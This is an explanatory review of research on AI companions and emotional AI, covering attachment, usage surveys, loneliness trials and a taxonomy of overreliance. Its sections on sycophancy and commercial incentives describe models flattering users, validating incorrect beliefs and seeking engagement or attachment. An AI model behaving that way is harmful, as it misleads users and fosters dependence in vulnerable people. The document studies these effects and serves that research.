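# The psychological influence of AI companions: risk analysis, the limits of manipulation and the role of mental health professionals

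## What AI companions and emotional AI are

An AI companion is a conversational system built or used for sustained social and emotional contact. In Replika and Character.AI, the best-known products of this kind, the user chats with a persona that plays a friend, mentor or romantic partner and can draw on earlier conversations. Many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, which were designed for other tasks. Emotional AI is a broader term for systems that infer people's emotions, express simulated emotion, or do both.

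Chatbots are about sixty years old. ELIZA, released in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and returning scripted lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. Later designers set out to build relationships with users. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on memory in AI companions, identifies two landmarks. In a month-long study, Bickmore and Picard showed that deliberate relationship-building could affect how much people liked and trusted a computer agent and wanted to keep using it. The developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot, combined emotional understanding with a model of each user to sustain engagement. The large change since then is the language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations. It can answer almost anything in a fitting tone, while ELIZA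 became repetitive or incoherent as soon as a user left the script.

### Kinds of system

Dedicated companion apps are designed to foster a continuing personal relationship. Character.AI offers customisable characters. Replika's makers advertise a friend "with no judgment, drama, or social anxiety involved". According to the Congressional Research Service, about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with the chatbot in 2022.

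People use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mainly for search, writing and coding. But these assistants answer in a conversational tone, can recall earlier conversations, and often do not avoid intimate subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that they did not design their chatbots for emotional support. Even so, Wei (2025), a psychiatrist, told a US House committee that many people turn to general chatbots for therapy, companionship and romantic connection.

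Therapy chatbots such as Wysa and Woebot guide users through exercises devised by clinicians, often from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Some of their output is scripted, which makes it more predictable but also duller. *Tool or Companion?* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) quotes a user of one rule-based app who found it "frustratingly dumb". Individual consumers can now use Woebot only through a health care provider, an employer or another partner of the company.

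The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has not approved any chatbot for mental health care, according to "AI Chatbots and Mental Health", which the US Government Accountability Office published on 20 November 2026. Two companies advertise an FDA designation that speeds up review but does not guarantee authorisation. Other firms market their apps as "wellness" products, which leaves the apps in what Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) calls a legal grey zone.

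In practice, these products overlap. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* similarly notes that language models regularly function as mental health tools. A definition based on use is harder to enforce than one based on purpose, but it seems better for studying psychological influence. One bill before the US Congress would cover only systems whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy, so it could exclude an assistant that a lonely person talks to every night.

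### Reading emotion and expressing it

The first part of emotional AI is inferring what a person feels. Researchers conceived this field, called affective computing, in the late 1990s, and by the late 2010s they could combine it with neural networks that process several kinds of signal at once. A typical system takes in words, tone of voice, timing or a video of the face, compares them with examples that people have labelled "sad" or "angry", and outputs the most likely label. A chatbot built on a language model may not have this separate step, and emotional wording in the user's message may instead directly make some replies more likely than others.

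Emotion recognition is limited by more than engineering, because it is doubtful whether outward signs reveal inner states. A system that agrees with its labellers 90% of the time has matched onlookers' guesses about what a person felt, and those guesses may be wrong. In a 2019 review of research on faces, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded that people express the same emotion in widely varying ways across cultures, situations and individuals, and that a scowl often communicates something other than an emotion. Text can also be misread, and Maurich Novelli and colleagues warn that a chatbot may be unable to tell a metaphor of distress from a real crisis. A companion's apparent insight into a user's mood is therefore best treated as a guess from partial evidence, and it is least trustworthy for people who mask what they feel.

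The second half is expression. Psychologists divide empathy into an affective part, sharing another person's feeling, and a cognitive part, understanding that feeling without taking it on. Chatbots produce the language of both from learned patterns, with no emotional experience behind it as far as most researchers can tell. In comparisons that Maurich Novelli and colleagues review, raters tended to judge AI replies more empathic than human ones, although the ratings could fall once people knew the source. When Wenger and colleagues let participants choose between empathy from a human and from an AI, participants generally chose the human, even though they often rated the AI's replies higher. Some theorists conclude that simulated empathy is not empathy at all, while others care only whether the recipient's needs are met. Whether needs are met is the more useful question for predicting how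 users will behave, but whether the empathy is real matters more for judging if a product deceives.

### How a bond forms

Attachment to a chatbot starts with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this attribution from the design choices that encourage it, such as a name, a voice, a face, emotional language and the word "I". The habit long predates computers. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched moving triangles and circles described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Fluent language is a much stronger cue than moving shapes, since until recently only people could produce it. Users thought even ELIZA understood them, and researchers still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

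*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best causal evidence on human-like cues. The researchers altered the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The warm versions joked, claimed lived experience, disclosed things about "themselves" and signalled interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to a version for short conversations every weekday over four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised users' sense of being understood by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, and their sadness at the end of conversations by about 6. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth.

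AI companions are always available, so a user can seek comfort at two in the morning without waking anyone, owing a favour or waiting for a reply. Most of the evidence on the effects of this comes from users' own reports, since few experiments vary availability by itself.

People confide in AI systems, and they tend to feel less exposed doing so than they would with another person. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, comfort with sharing personal information averaged 68 out of 100 across all versions, well above every other marker of attachment. Participants assigned to discuss emotional and personal subjects scored almost 9 points higher on reliance than those assigned to debate UK policy, whereas the warm persona added less than 3 points. People may therefore come to rely considerably on a plain assistant if they discuss their troubles with it.

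When users disclose something about themselves, the system can respond to it, and a reply that reflects their own words back can make them feel heard. Feeling heard is probably the most important step in this process. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, it accounted for much of the momentary relief from loneliness that companions gave.

Memory is meant to sustain the user's bond with a companion from one day to the next. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that a language model had classed as relevant to teenagers. It traces the feeling of a mutual relationship to three features: replies that fit what the user just said, continuity across conversations, and the impression of a distinct personality. Users described guilt, obligation or grief even when they knew the companion was artificial.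 The study shows how users describe such bonds but not how common they are, because its sample came from searches for posts about attachment and overuse. The idea that memory strengthens the bond has limited experimental support. In the UK trial, giving the model access to a user's earlier chats made no measurable difference to how engaging or likeable participants found it.

### Attachment theory applied to chatbots

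Attachment theory, first developed to explain infants' bonds with their caregivers, holds that distress activates an innate system that drives people to seek out a figure they see as protective. Psychologists later extended it to adult partners, pets and objects, so the theory does not require that the figure return the feeling. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that the theory also applies to bonds with AI companions, because users show all four established markers of attachment.

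The first marker is proximity maintenance, the wish to stay close. In an interview study of 14 Replika users, respondents talked to the app daily, and some kept it open while they worked. In another study, Replika users rated themselves closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. The second marker is separation distress. After Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay, users' Reddit posts showed more sadness and longing for the old persona. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. The third marker is a safe haven, a source of comfort in distress, and users commonly report such relief. The fourth is a secure base, a source of support that gives people the confidence to explore because they can return to it. De Freitas says the evidence for this marker is the most tentative.

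He goes further and calls companions "hyper" attachment objects. A companion is responsive, validating and available all at once, whereas celebrities and possessions do not answer back and human partners are sometimes asleep, busy or critical. A companion can also express needs of its own, which activates a second system, caregiving, that moves people to protect someone who seems vulnerable. A user who feels responsible for a companion has another reason not to leave.

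The argument is persuasive for devoted users of dedicated apps but much less so for everyone else. ChatGPT users who were asked the closeness question ranked the assistant below every human relationship. Replika users also vary. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites work by Pentina and colleagues in which some users were just playing, some used the chatbot to reflect on themselves, and some felt a bond that mattered to them. Xie and Pentina found that attachment could develop when people were distressed and isolated and the chatbot offered emotional support and security. *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students* (2026) reports that how students engaged with ChatGPT closely reflected how they related to people. Some scholars resist the word "relationship", and others compare these bonds with the one-sided attachments that fans form to celebrities. Attachment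 theory can be applied without settling that dispute because its markers describe only what the human does and feels.

### Sycophancy and commercial incentives

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its replies less accurate or harms the user's interests. After a model's initial training on text, developers commonly adjust it to give replies that people prefer. Since people often prefer agreement to correction, the model can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

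The same pressure can favour warmth. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score 100 leading AI models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. Quick ratings are also a poor guide for developers to what people will want later. In the first session of Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points. Warmth may also reduce accuracy. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), cites a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs. Users and companies can reduce sycophancy through prompts and settings, but GAO notes that there is no universal way to turn it off. Sycophancy is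 most dangerous for users who are already ill.

Companies also have a financial motive to keep people talking, which varies with their business model. Replika gives away simple chat and charges for features such as role-play, image generation and a choice of relationship status. With a flat subscription, a company earns nothing extra from longer conversations, and each reply uses computing power. It earns more when users renew, and a user who would grieve for the companion is unlikely to cancel. In-app purchases reward time more directly, because each session is another chance to sell something. Advertising ties revenue to time most closely, because users see more advertisements the longer they stay.

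De Freitas writes that consumer companion apps typically make their money from engagement, and Knox and colleagues cite XiaoIce, which its developers explicitly optimised for engagement. This incentive does not prove that any given feature is exploitative, since people also return to products that do them good. But it makes time spent a poor measure of benefit, and a company that tracks little else will not notice when time spent no longer reflects benefit.

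### How many people use them

Estimates range from a few per cent to nearly three-quarters, mostly because surveys ask different people different questions.

The best source on US adults is a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026, reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). About half of adults (49%) use chatbots. According to Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 10% of all adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship, or roughly one in five and one in twelve of chatbot users. Adults under 30 are more likely to use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and one in five do so.

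According to GAO, nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 reported using a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. The figure appears to come from *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of that age group in November 2025. *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2025) reports a share of about one in eight from an earlier survey by researchers from the same institutions, which suggests that use has grown.

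| Population and date | What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Companionship | 4% |
| US adults, February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| US ages 12 to 21, 2025 | Mental health advice | Nearly 20% |
| UK adults in a trial, 2025 paper | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| US ages 13 to 17, spring 2025 | Any use of an AI companion, ever | 72% |

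The UK figure comes from participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who were asked before it began. The sample matched the census, but its members had agreed to talk to an AI for research, and the question combined three uses. Only 8% reported any of these uses weekly. General-purpose systems were far more common than purpose-built companions (68% against 5%).

The teenage figure comes from a survey of 1,060 teenagers by Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that studies children and media. It includes anyone who had tried a companion once. 13% used one daily, and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. According to the Congressional Research Service, the figure may also include teenagers who used general chatbots as companions.

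Company figures are larger and less informative. De Freitas lists more than 660 million users for XiaoIce, 28 million active users for Character.AI and 2.5 million users for Replika. The Congressional Research Service cites 220 million downloads of companion apps worldwide by July 2025. Downloads include apps that people abandon after a day, and "users" can mean anyone who ever opened an account. Regular use does not imply a deep bond. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results from a survey of 404 regular companion users, whose most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about the technology.

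## Effects on loneliness, well-being and social life

Talking to an AI companion often makes people feel better for a while, but trials that followed users for several weeks have mostly found no lasting fall in loneliness. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and less contact with other people. These findings can all be true because loneliness can be a passing feeling, which a good conversation can relieve, or a lasting sense that one's relationships fall short of what one wants. Many researchers measure the lasting form with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about experiences such as feeling left out or lacking companionship.

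Studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. An effect of 0.1 SD is small and would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

### Relief after one conversation

In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based AI assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The comparison with YouTube suggests that companions do more than distract people. But lonely people usually lack close relationships, so matching a conversation with a stranger is a modest result. The relief also appeared when people used a companion over a week, though De Freitas still describes it as temporary.

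The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that such relief can fade with repetition. Participants rated their mood immediately before and after each conversation. The warm, relationship-seeking versions of the model left them about 2.5 points more positive on a 100-point scale than the cold versions did. But the improvement from the warm versions shrank by about 0.12 points per session, or more than 2 points over twenty sessions.

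People can also feel close to a companion and stay lonely. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five profiles, from those who treated it as a useful object to those who felt an intimate bond. Users with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between profiles. Someone who feels cared for by a companion may still have nobody to call in an emergency, and a loneliness questionnaire is more likely to detect that lack of support than the feeling of being cared for.

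### Trials lasting several weeks

The best evidence on longer use comes from a few randomised trials, which differ in what they compared. Li, Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had new students text a supportive chatbot, text a randomly chosen fellow student or write a journal (UBC Psychology, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared Replika with word games. Kirk and colleagues compared versions of one model. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of using ChatGPT in a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. In the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid regular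 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants.

| Trial | Participants and length | Groups | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBC Psychology | 296 first-semester students, 2 weeks | Chatbot, human peer or one-sentence daily journal | Fell only with a human peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults, of whom 155 finished, 3 weeks | Replika or word games, 10 minutes a day | No significant difference |
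| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults, 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; personal, non-personal or open-ended topics | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, 4 weeks | Warmer or colder model; emotional or political topics | No significant difference in a combined score for loneliness and social connection |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users, 2 weeks | No AI for 14 days or for 1 day | 0.10 SD lower after 14 days without AI |

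The student trial is the most direct test of whether a chatbot can substitute for a person. The researchers designed the chatbot, "Sam", to be an ideal supportive friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% among those who texted Sam, the same as for journaling. Yet students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so the trial found momentary relief but no lasting change.

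Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Li suggests that people may need to give support as well as receive it, which is plausible, though the trial did not test it separately. The human partners had other advantages. De Freitas points out that the students had briefly met them in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier sessions. A fellow student can also become a real friend. Dunn adds that students have many chances to meet people, so companions might do more for someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone.

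Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, social health or relationships. Their trial can rule out a large average effect but not a small one. Fewer than 80 people finished in each group, so a simple comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.45 SD or more. Detecting a difference of 0.1 SD in the same way would take about 1,600 people per group. After one and two weeks, the Replika group did express a stronger wish for company and support than the group playing word games (about 1.9 against 1.5 on a five-point scale), but this difference was gone by the third week. Talking to Replika may have made people want company more, or left them wanting something it did not provide.

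The same trial also gives reason for caution about testimonials. Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships with family and friends, but they scored no better on a separate social health questionnaire.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the revised paper by Fang and colleagues detected no significant effects of voice or topic on any of its four outcomes: loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) had reported more striking findings than those in the table. Voice modes went with better well-being when people used them briefly, and personal conversations went with more loneliness. The revised result supersedes these findings. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether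 ChatGPT itself made people more or less lonely.

Kirk and colleagues had a large enough sample to make a null result informative. The difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold versions was 0.00 SD, with a margin of error of 0.05. Topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed emotional subjects for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD worse than people who debated politics. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional group had about the same emotional health and the political group had better. Emotional conversations may therefore have deprived people of a benefit they could have had elsewhere, without directly harming them. This last comparison is weaker than the rest because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group.

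Zhao and colleagues found the only clear effect of AI use itself on loneliness, and it was small. Most participants were not companion users, as 84% used ChatGPT mainly for productivity and only about 3% of the conversations they shared concerned relationships or personal reflection. Giving up AI for two weeks reduced loneliness by 0.10 SD compared with giving it up for a day. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference was 0.16 SD. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

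A replication would be useful for several reasons. The researchers chose a sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD, three times what they found. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar estimates. Participants knew what they had given up and may have expected to socialise more. Only people who would accept $40 a week to abstain could join, which probably excluded the users most attached to their chatbots.

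### What therapy chatbots add

Trials of purpose-built therapy chatbots have found clearer benefits, mainly for symptoms of depression and anxiety. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, describes a trial of Woebot in which young adults' depressive symptoms fell within two weeks, compared with a group that received only information. He also cites a meta-analysis that found small to moderate improvements in depression and anxiety, but cautions that many of these studies had short follow-up and weak or no comparison groups.

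Therabot, developed at Dartmouth College, is the best-known therapy chatbot that generates its own replies. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks of Therabot or to a waiting list. Among participants with major depression, symptom scores fell by about 6 points with Therabot and by less than 3 on the waiting list, a large effect by the standards of the field. However, the comparison favors Therabot because people on a waiting list receive no attention and know they are missing the treatment. The trial also does not show that Therabot works as well as a human therapist.

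These results do not automatically apply to companion apps. A therapy chatbot works towards a defined goal within limits set by its designers, while a companion follows the conversation wherever it goes. Therabot's researchers also reviewed its messages and could step in. A therapist will often question a patient's distorted belief and help the patient tolerate the discomfort, whereas a sycophantic companion may agree with the belief. The trials also measured different outcomes, and a fall in depression scores over four weeks is little evidence of whether someone who talks to a companion every night for a year will see less of their friends.

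Some of the benefit of therapy chatbots may carry over to companions. Grohol attributes the chatbots' effects partly to structured reflection and partly to disclosure. In an experiment by Lucas and colleagues, people told a computer agent more about symptoms such as depression than they told a human interviewer. Companions offer the same freedom to disclose, but usually without the structured exercises. A product can also offer both. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' emotional and general well-being, compared with students who did not get the app. That result is encouraging for companions designed around well-being, but it is weaker evidence about romantic role-play or apps that earn money from long sessions.

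### Contact with other people

Many worries about companions assume that time and effort spent on an AI displace time and effort spent on other people. The best causal evidence for this comes from the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people who gave up AI had more in-person interactions than the comparison group (by 0.18 SD). The difference in their daily number of interactions grew over the two weeks. They did not work significantly more or less. Some described asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues instead of asking a chatbot. But only about 8% of written responses mentioned such a switch, and 42% described little or no change in social life.

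This kind of displacement does not require an emotional bond. For example, a question about a recipe can be a reason to call a parent, but not if an assistant has already answered it. Participants who had held a ChatGPT account for longer became less lonely when they stopped using AI, while their usual daily hours of AI use made no difference. Long-standing habits may matter more than daily hours, but people with older accounts may also differ in other ways.

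*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest-running evidence on whether chatbot use displaces time with other people among companion users. The study surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. At follow-up, people who used chatbots more intensely spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both associations were modest. Each 1 SD increase in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 SD less in-person time, and each 1 SD decrease in in-person time was associated with about 0.14 SD lower well-being. Multiplied together, these figures predict about 0.02 SD lower well-being through reduced in-person time for each 1 SD increase in intensity of use.

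The timing of the measurements is a more serious limitation than the size. Zhang and colleagues accounted for participants' well-being and chatbot use a year earlier, but measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey. Someone who became depressed, withdrew from friends and then turned to a chatbot would produce the same pattern as someone whose chatbot use came first. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and nobody knows whether they fared better or worse than those who did.

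Companions that always agree might also make time with friends feel like harder work by comparison. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 participants. In one that lasted three weeks, users of a sycophantic AI became nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When participants could choose between AI styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel most understood.

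AI companions do not necessarily displace human contact. Grohol cites a review of research on the internet and loneliness, by Nowland and colleagues, which found that online contact can help people reconnect with others. People who find company threatening can instead use online contact to avoid it. Two people who spend the same amount of time with a companion may therefore see opposite effects on their social lives.

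### Why the studies conflict

The International AI Safety Report 2026 (Bengio et al.) concludes that the evidence on AI companions is mixed. Some studies link heavy use to more loneliness and less social contact, while others find no measurable effect or some benefit. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in study design. The report also says that a small share of users show signs of growing loneliness and reduced social engagement.

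Selection is probably the largest problem, because lonely people have more reason to seek a companion. Companion users may therefore be lonelier than other people even if the product does nothing or helps them. An earlier survey, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), questioned 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI. Those with smaller social networks were more likely to use it for companionship, and companionship use was associated with lower well-being. A single survey cannot show whether the companionship use or the lower well-being came first.

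Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months to test which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation, which was measured with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Folk told 404 Media that the effects on isolation were small in both directions, and he cautioned against calling them a spiral because other changes in people's lives could drive both isolation and chatbot use. Folk and Dunn also call their analysis exploratory, so it suggests that loneliness and chatbot use can reinforce each other but is weaker evidence that they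 usually do.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants decided how much to use ChatGPT. Those who used it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version the researchers gave them. Because participants chose their own level of use, this finding is a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Heavy use may have harmed these people, but it is equally possible that something else affected both their use and their well-being. Someone going through a divorce, for example, might talk to a chatbot more and feel lonelier in the same month.

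The association between AI companionship and loneliness can even reverse in a different population. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. Those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not, by about 1.2 points on a short loneliness scale. The gap was widest among people with few human ties (1.6 points) and narrowest among the well connected (0.7). But among companionship users, those who depended more on the AI emotionally were lonelier. This was a single survey of volunteers, and it cannot show whether AI use affected loneliness or loneliness affected AI use. Still, it shows why AI companions can look beneficial when a study compares users with non-users, but harmful when it compares heavy users with light users.

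Some researchers try to approximate an experiment with data on people who chose for themselves whether to use an AI companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with Reddit posts and reports mixed changes among users. They expressed grief more and wrote more about other people, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. Such posts are hard to interpret, because someone who is getting better may sound worse after learning to talk openly about loneliness.

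The result also depends on the comparison group. The students who texted Sam did no better than students who wrote a sentence a day, and worse than students who texted each other. A comparison with journaling alone would have shown that the chatbot improved mood but did not change loneliness. Compared with human peers, it looked like a poor substitute. The fair comparison depends on what a user would otherwise do, and a student surrounded by classmates has better options than a housebound widower.

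### How an average can hide harm

Suppose that 1,000 people start using a companion, and a questionnaire scores their loneliness from 0 to 60. Loneliness falls by 1 point for 950 of them and rises by 10 points for the other 50. The average user is then 0.45 points less lonely, so a study that reported only this average would describe a slight benefit, although one user in twenty had become much lonelier. At that rate, a trial the size of Guingrich and Graziano's, with 78 people finishing in the chatbot group, would include about four such users.

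OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions with automated classifiers and found that signs of emotional engagement were rare. Even among the heaviest users of voice mode, only a small group showed these signs in a large part of their use. People in that group were more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. OpenAI acknowledged that effects on so few people might not show up in platform-wide averages.

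A larger sample makes an average more precise but does not show how much individuals differ from it. Researchers also have to count how many people get much worse and compare that number with the number in the control group, because some people become lonelier without any chatbot. It helps to decide in advance which users might respond differently, such as people with few friends, because a study that tests enough subgroups will probably appear to find harm in one of them by chance.

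In their trial, Kirk and colleagues counted participants who became sadder at parting from the AI over the month while liking it less. They treat this pattern as a possible early sign of dependence, not a diagnosis. For every 23 people who used a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person showed the pattern, even though the two groups had the same average emotional health. When people had emotional conversations with a warm model, as they often do in companion apps, the figure was one additional person in every 11.

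## When emotional reliance becomes overreliance

Researchers who study dependence on AI often mean different things by it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and found that many used "reliance", "dependence" and "addiction" interchangeably, sometimes without defining any of them. A researcher who counts everyone who confides in a chatbot will find far more dependence than one who counts only people whose social lives have been ruined.

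A nurse might talk to a companion after night shifts. If she turns to it for comfort or to calm down, that is emotional reliance. If she is fond of this particular companion and would miss it, she is attached to it. Reliance and attachment can each occur without the other. For example, someone may vent to whichever chatbot is open and feel nothing for it. The nurse's reliance becomes overreliance if she keeps going back after deciding to stop, will confide in nobody else, or no longer trusts her own judgement without it.

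Relational harm is a bad consequence of the relationship with the companion. For example, the nurse's marriage might suffer because she has stopped talking to her husband. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates relational harm from overreliance to test whether one accompanies the other. It also requires the harm to be linked to the AI, so the nurse's sadness about her father's illness doesn't count just because she tells the companion about it. Addiction is a stronger claim than any of these, because it implies a disorder in which a person has lost control of a behaviour and continues it despite serious damage.

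### Why hours of use cannot set the threshold

When people use AI to make factual decisions, overreliance is fairly easy to define as accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. That definition doesn't work for comfort, which has no right answer to check against. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a threshold based on intensity alone would require someone to decide how much emotional support from an AI is too much.

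Time spent with a chatbot is a poor measure of overreliance. Someone who spends three hours writing a fantasy story with a chatbot may just be enjoying a hobby, while someone who spends five minutes a day asking it whether to forgive a partner may be overreliant if they always do what it suggests. The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder also sets no number of hours. It requires impaired control, growing priority for gaming over other activities, and continued play despite harm, typically over 12 months.

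Nguyen and colleagues instead look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. These qualities concern whether a person can stop, still turns to other people, and still makes up their own mind. Time spent can still be a warning sign, since the definition also mentions reliance that grows more intense. A jump from twenty minutes a day to four hours is a good reason to ask what changed.

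### The Taxonomy of Relational Risks

To look for these patterns in real conversations, Nguyen and colleagues built the Taxonomy of Relational Risks. They drew 14 behaviours related to overreliance from 44 earlier papers, and 35 kinds of relational harm from another 69. They applied both lists to chat histories that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated for an earlier study. They removed 41 conversations that consisted only of role-play, which left 114 from 110 people. Three to five researchers labelled each conversation message by message, and a label counted only if a majority agreed.

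| Behaviour | Conversations (of 114) | User messages | Best detection score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the AI as a real companion | 58 | 457 | 0.70 |
| Shares details of private life | 35 | 608 | 0.85 |
| Trusts its personal advice | 22 | 201 | 0.91 |
| Depends on it for comfort or closeness | 16 | 178 | 0.78 |
| Lets it judge feelings or major personal choices | 13 | 87 | 0.93 |
| Takes on emotions from its replies | 9 | 32 | 0.91 |
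| Is upset when it falls out of its role | 8 | 42 | 0.77 |
| Feels hurt or rejected by it | 6 | 24 | 0.78 |
| Calls it uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 5 | 16 | 0.96 |
| Feels less need to talk to people | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Says it fills a gap in human contact | 4 | 7 | 1.00 |
| Makes it part of their identity | 3 | 26 | 0.91 |
| Fears or grieves its loss or change | 2 | 27 | 0.96 |
| Keeps returning despite trying to stop | 1 | 1 | 0 |

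At least one behaviour appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), but in only 1,243 of the users' 12,726 messages (9.8%). Five conversations contained 61% of those messages. Observable harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%).

Sharing private details and treating the AI as a companion account for 62% of all the labels, and Nguyen and colleagues say that neither is a problem in itself. It is hard to get emotional support from anyone without telling them something about your life. We therefore can't conclude that 63% of these users were overreliant. The behaviours closest to the researchers' definition of overreliance were much rarer. Users handed over important judgements to the AI in 13 conversations, called it irreplaceable in five, and described returning to it compulsively in one.

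The harm figure is also hard to interpret. The most common labels were negative emotions (37 instances), dependency (19) and anger (14). Dependency is listed as a harm and emotional dependence as a behaviour, so the two lists overlap partly by definition. Some of the bad feelings followed reasonable replies. One woman became distressed when the chatbot suggested seeing a therapist and she could not afford one, and another felt bad on realising that she should not have mocked her boyfriend's interests. A clearer example of relational harm is a user who felt guilty for not making enough time for her companion.

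Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models (Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7) could detect the behaviours. The models judged one message at a time, with up to five messages on either side for context. The F1 score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases that a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one setup met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 of at least 0.70. No setup detected any case of compulsive return or of feeling less need to talk to people. These are two of the most important signs of overreliance, but the data contained only six examples of them.

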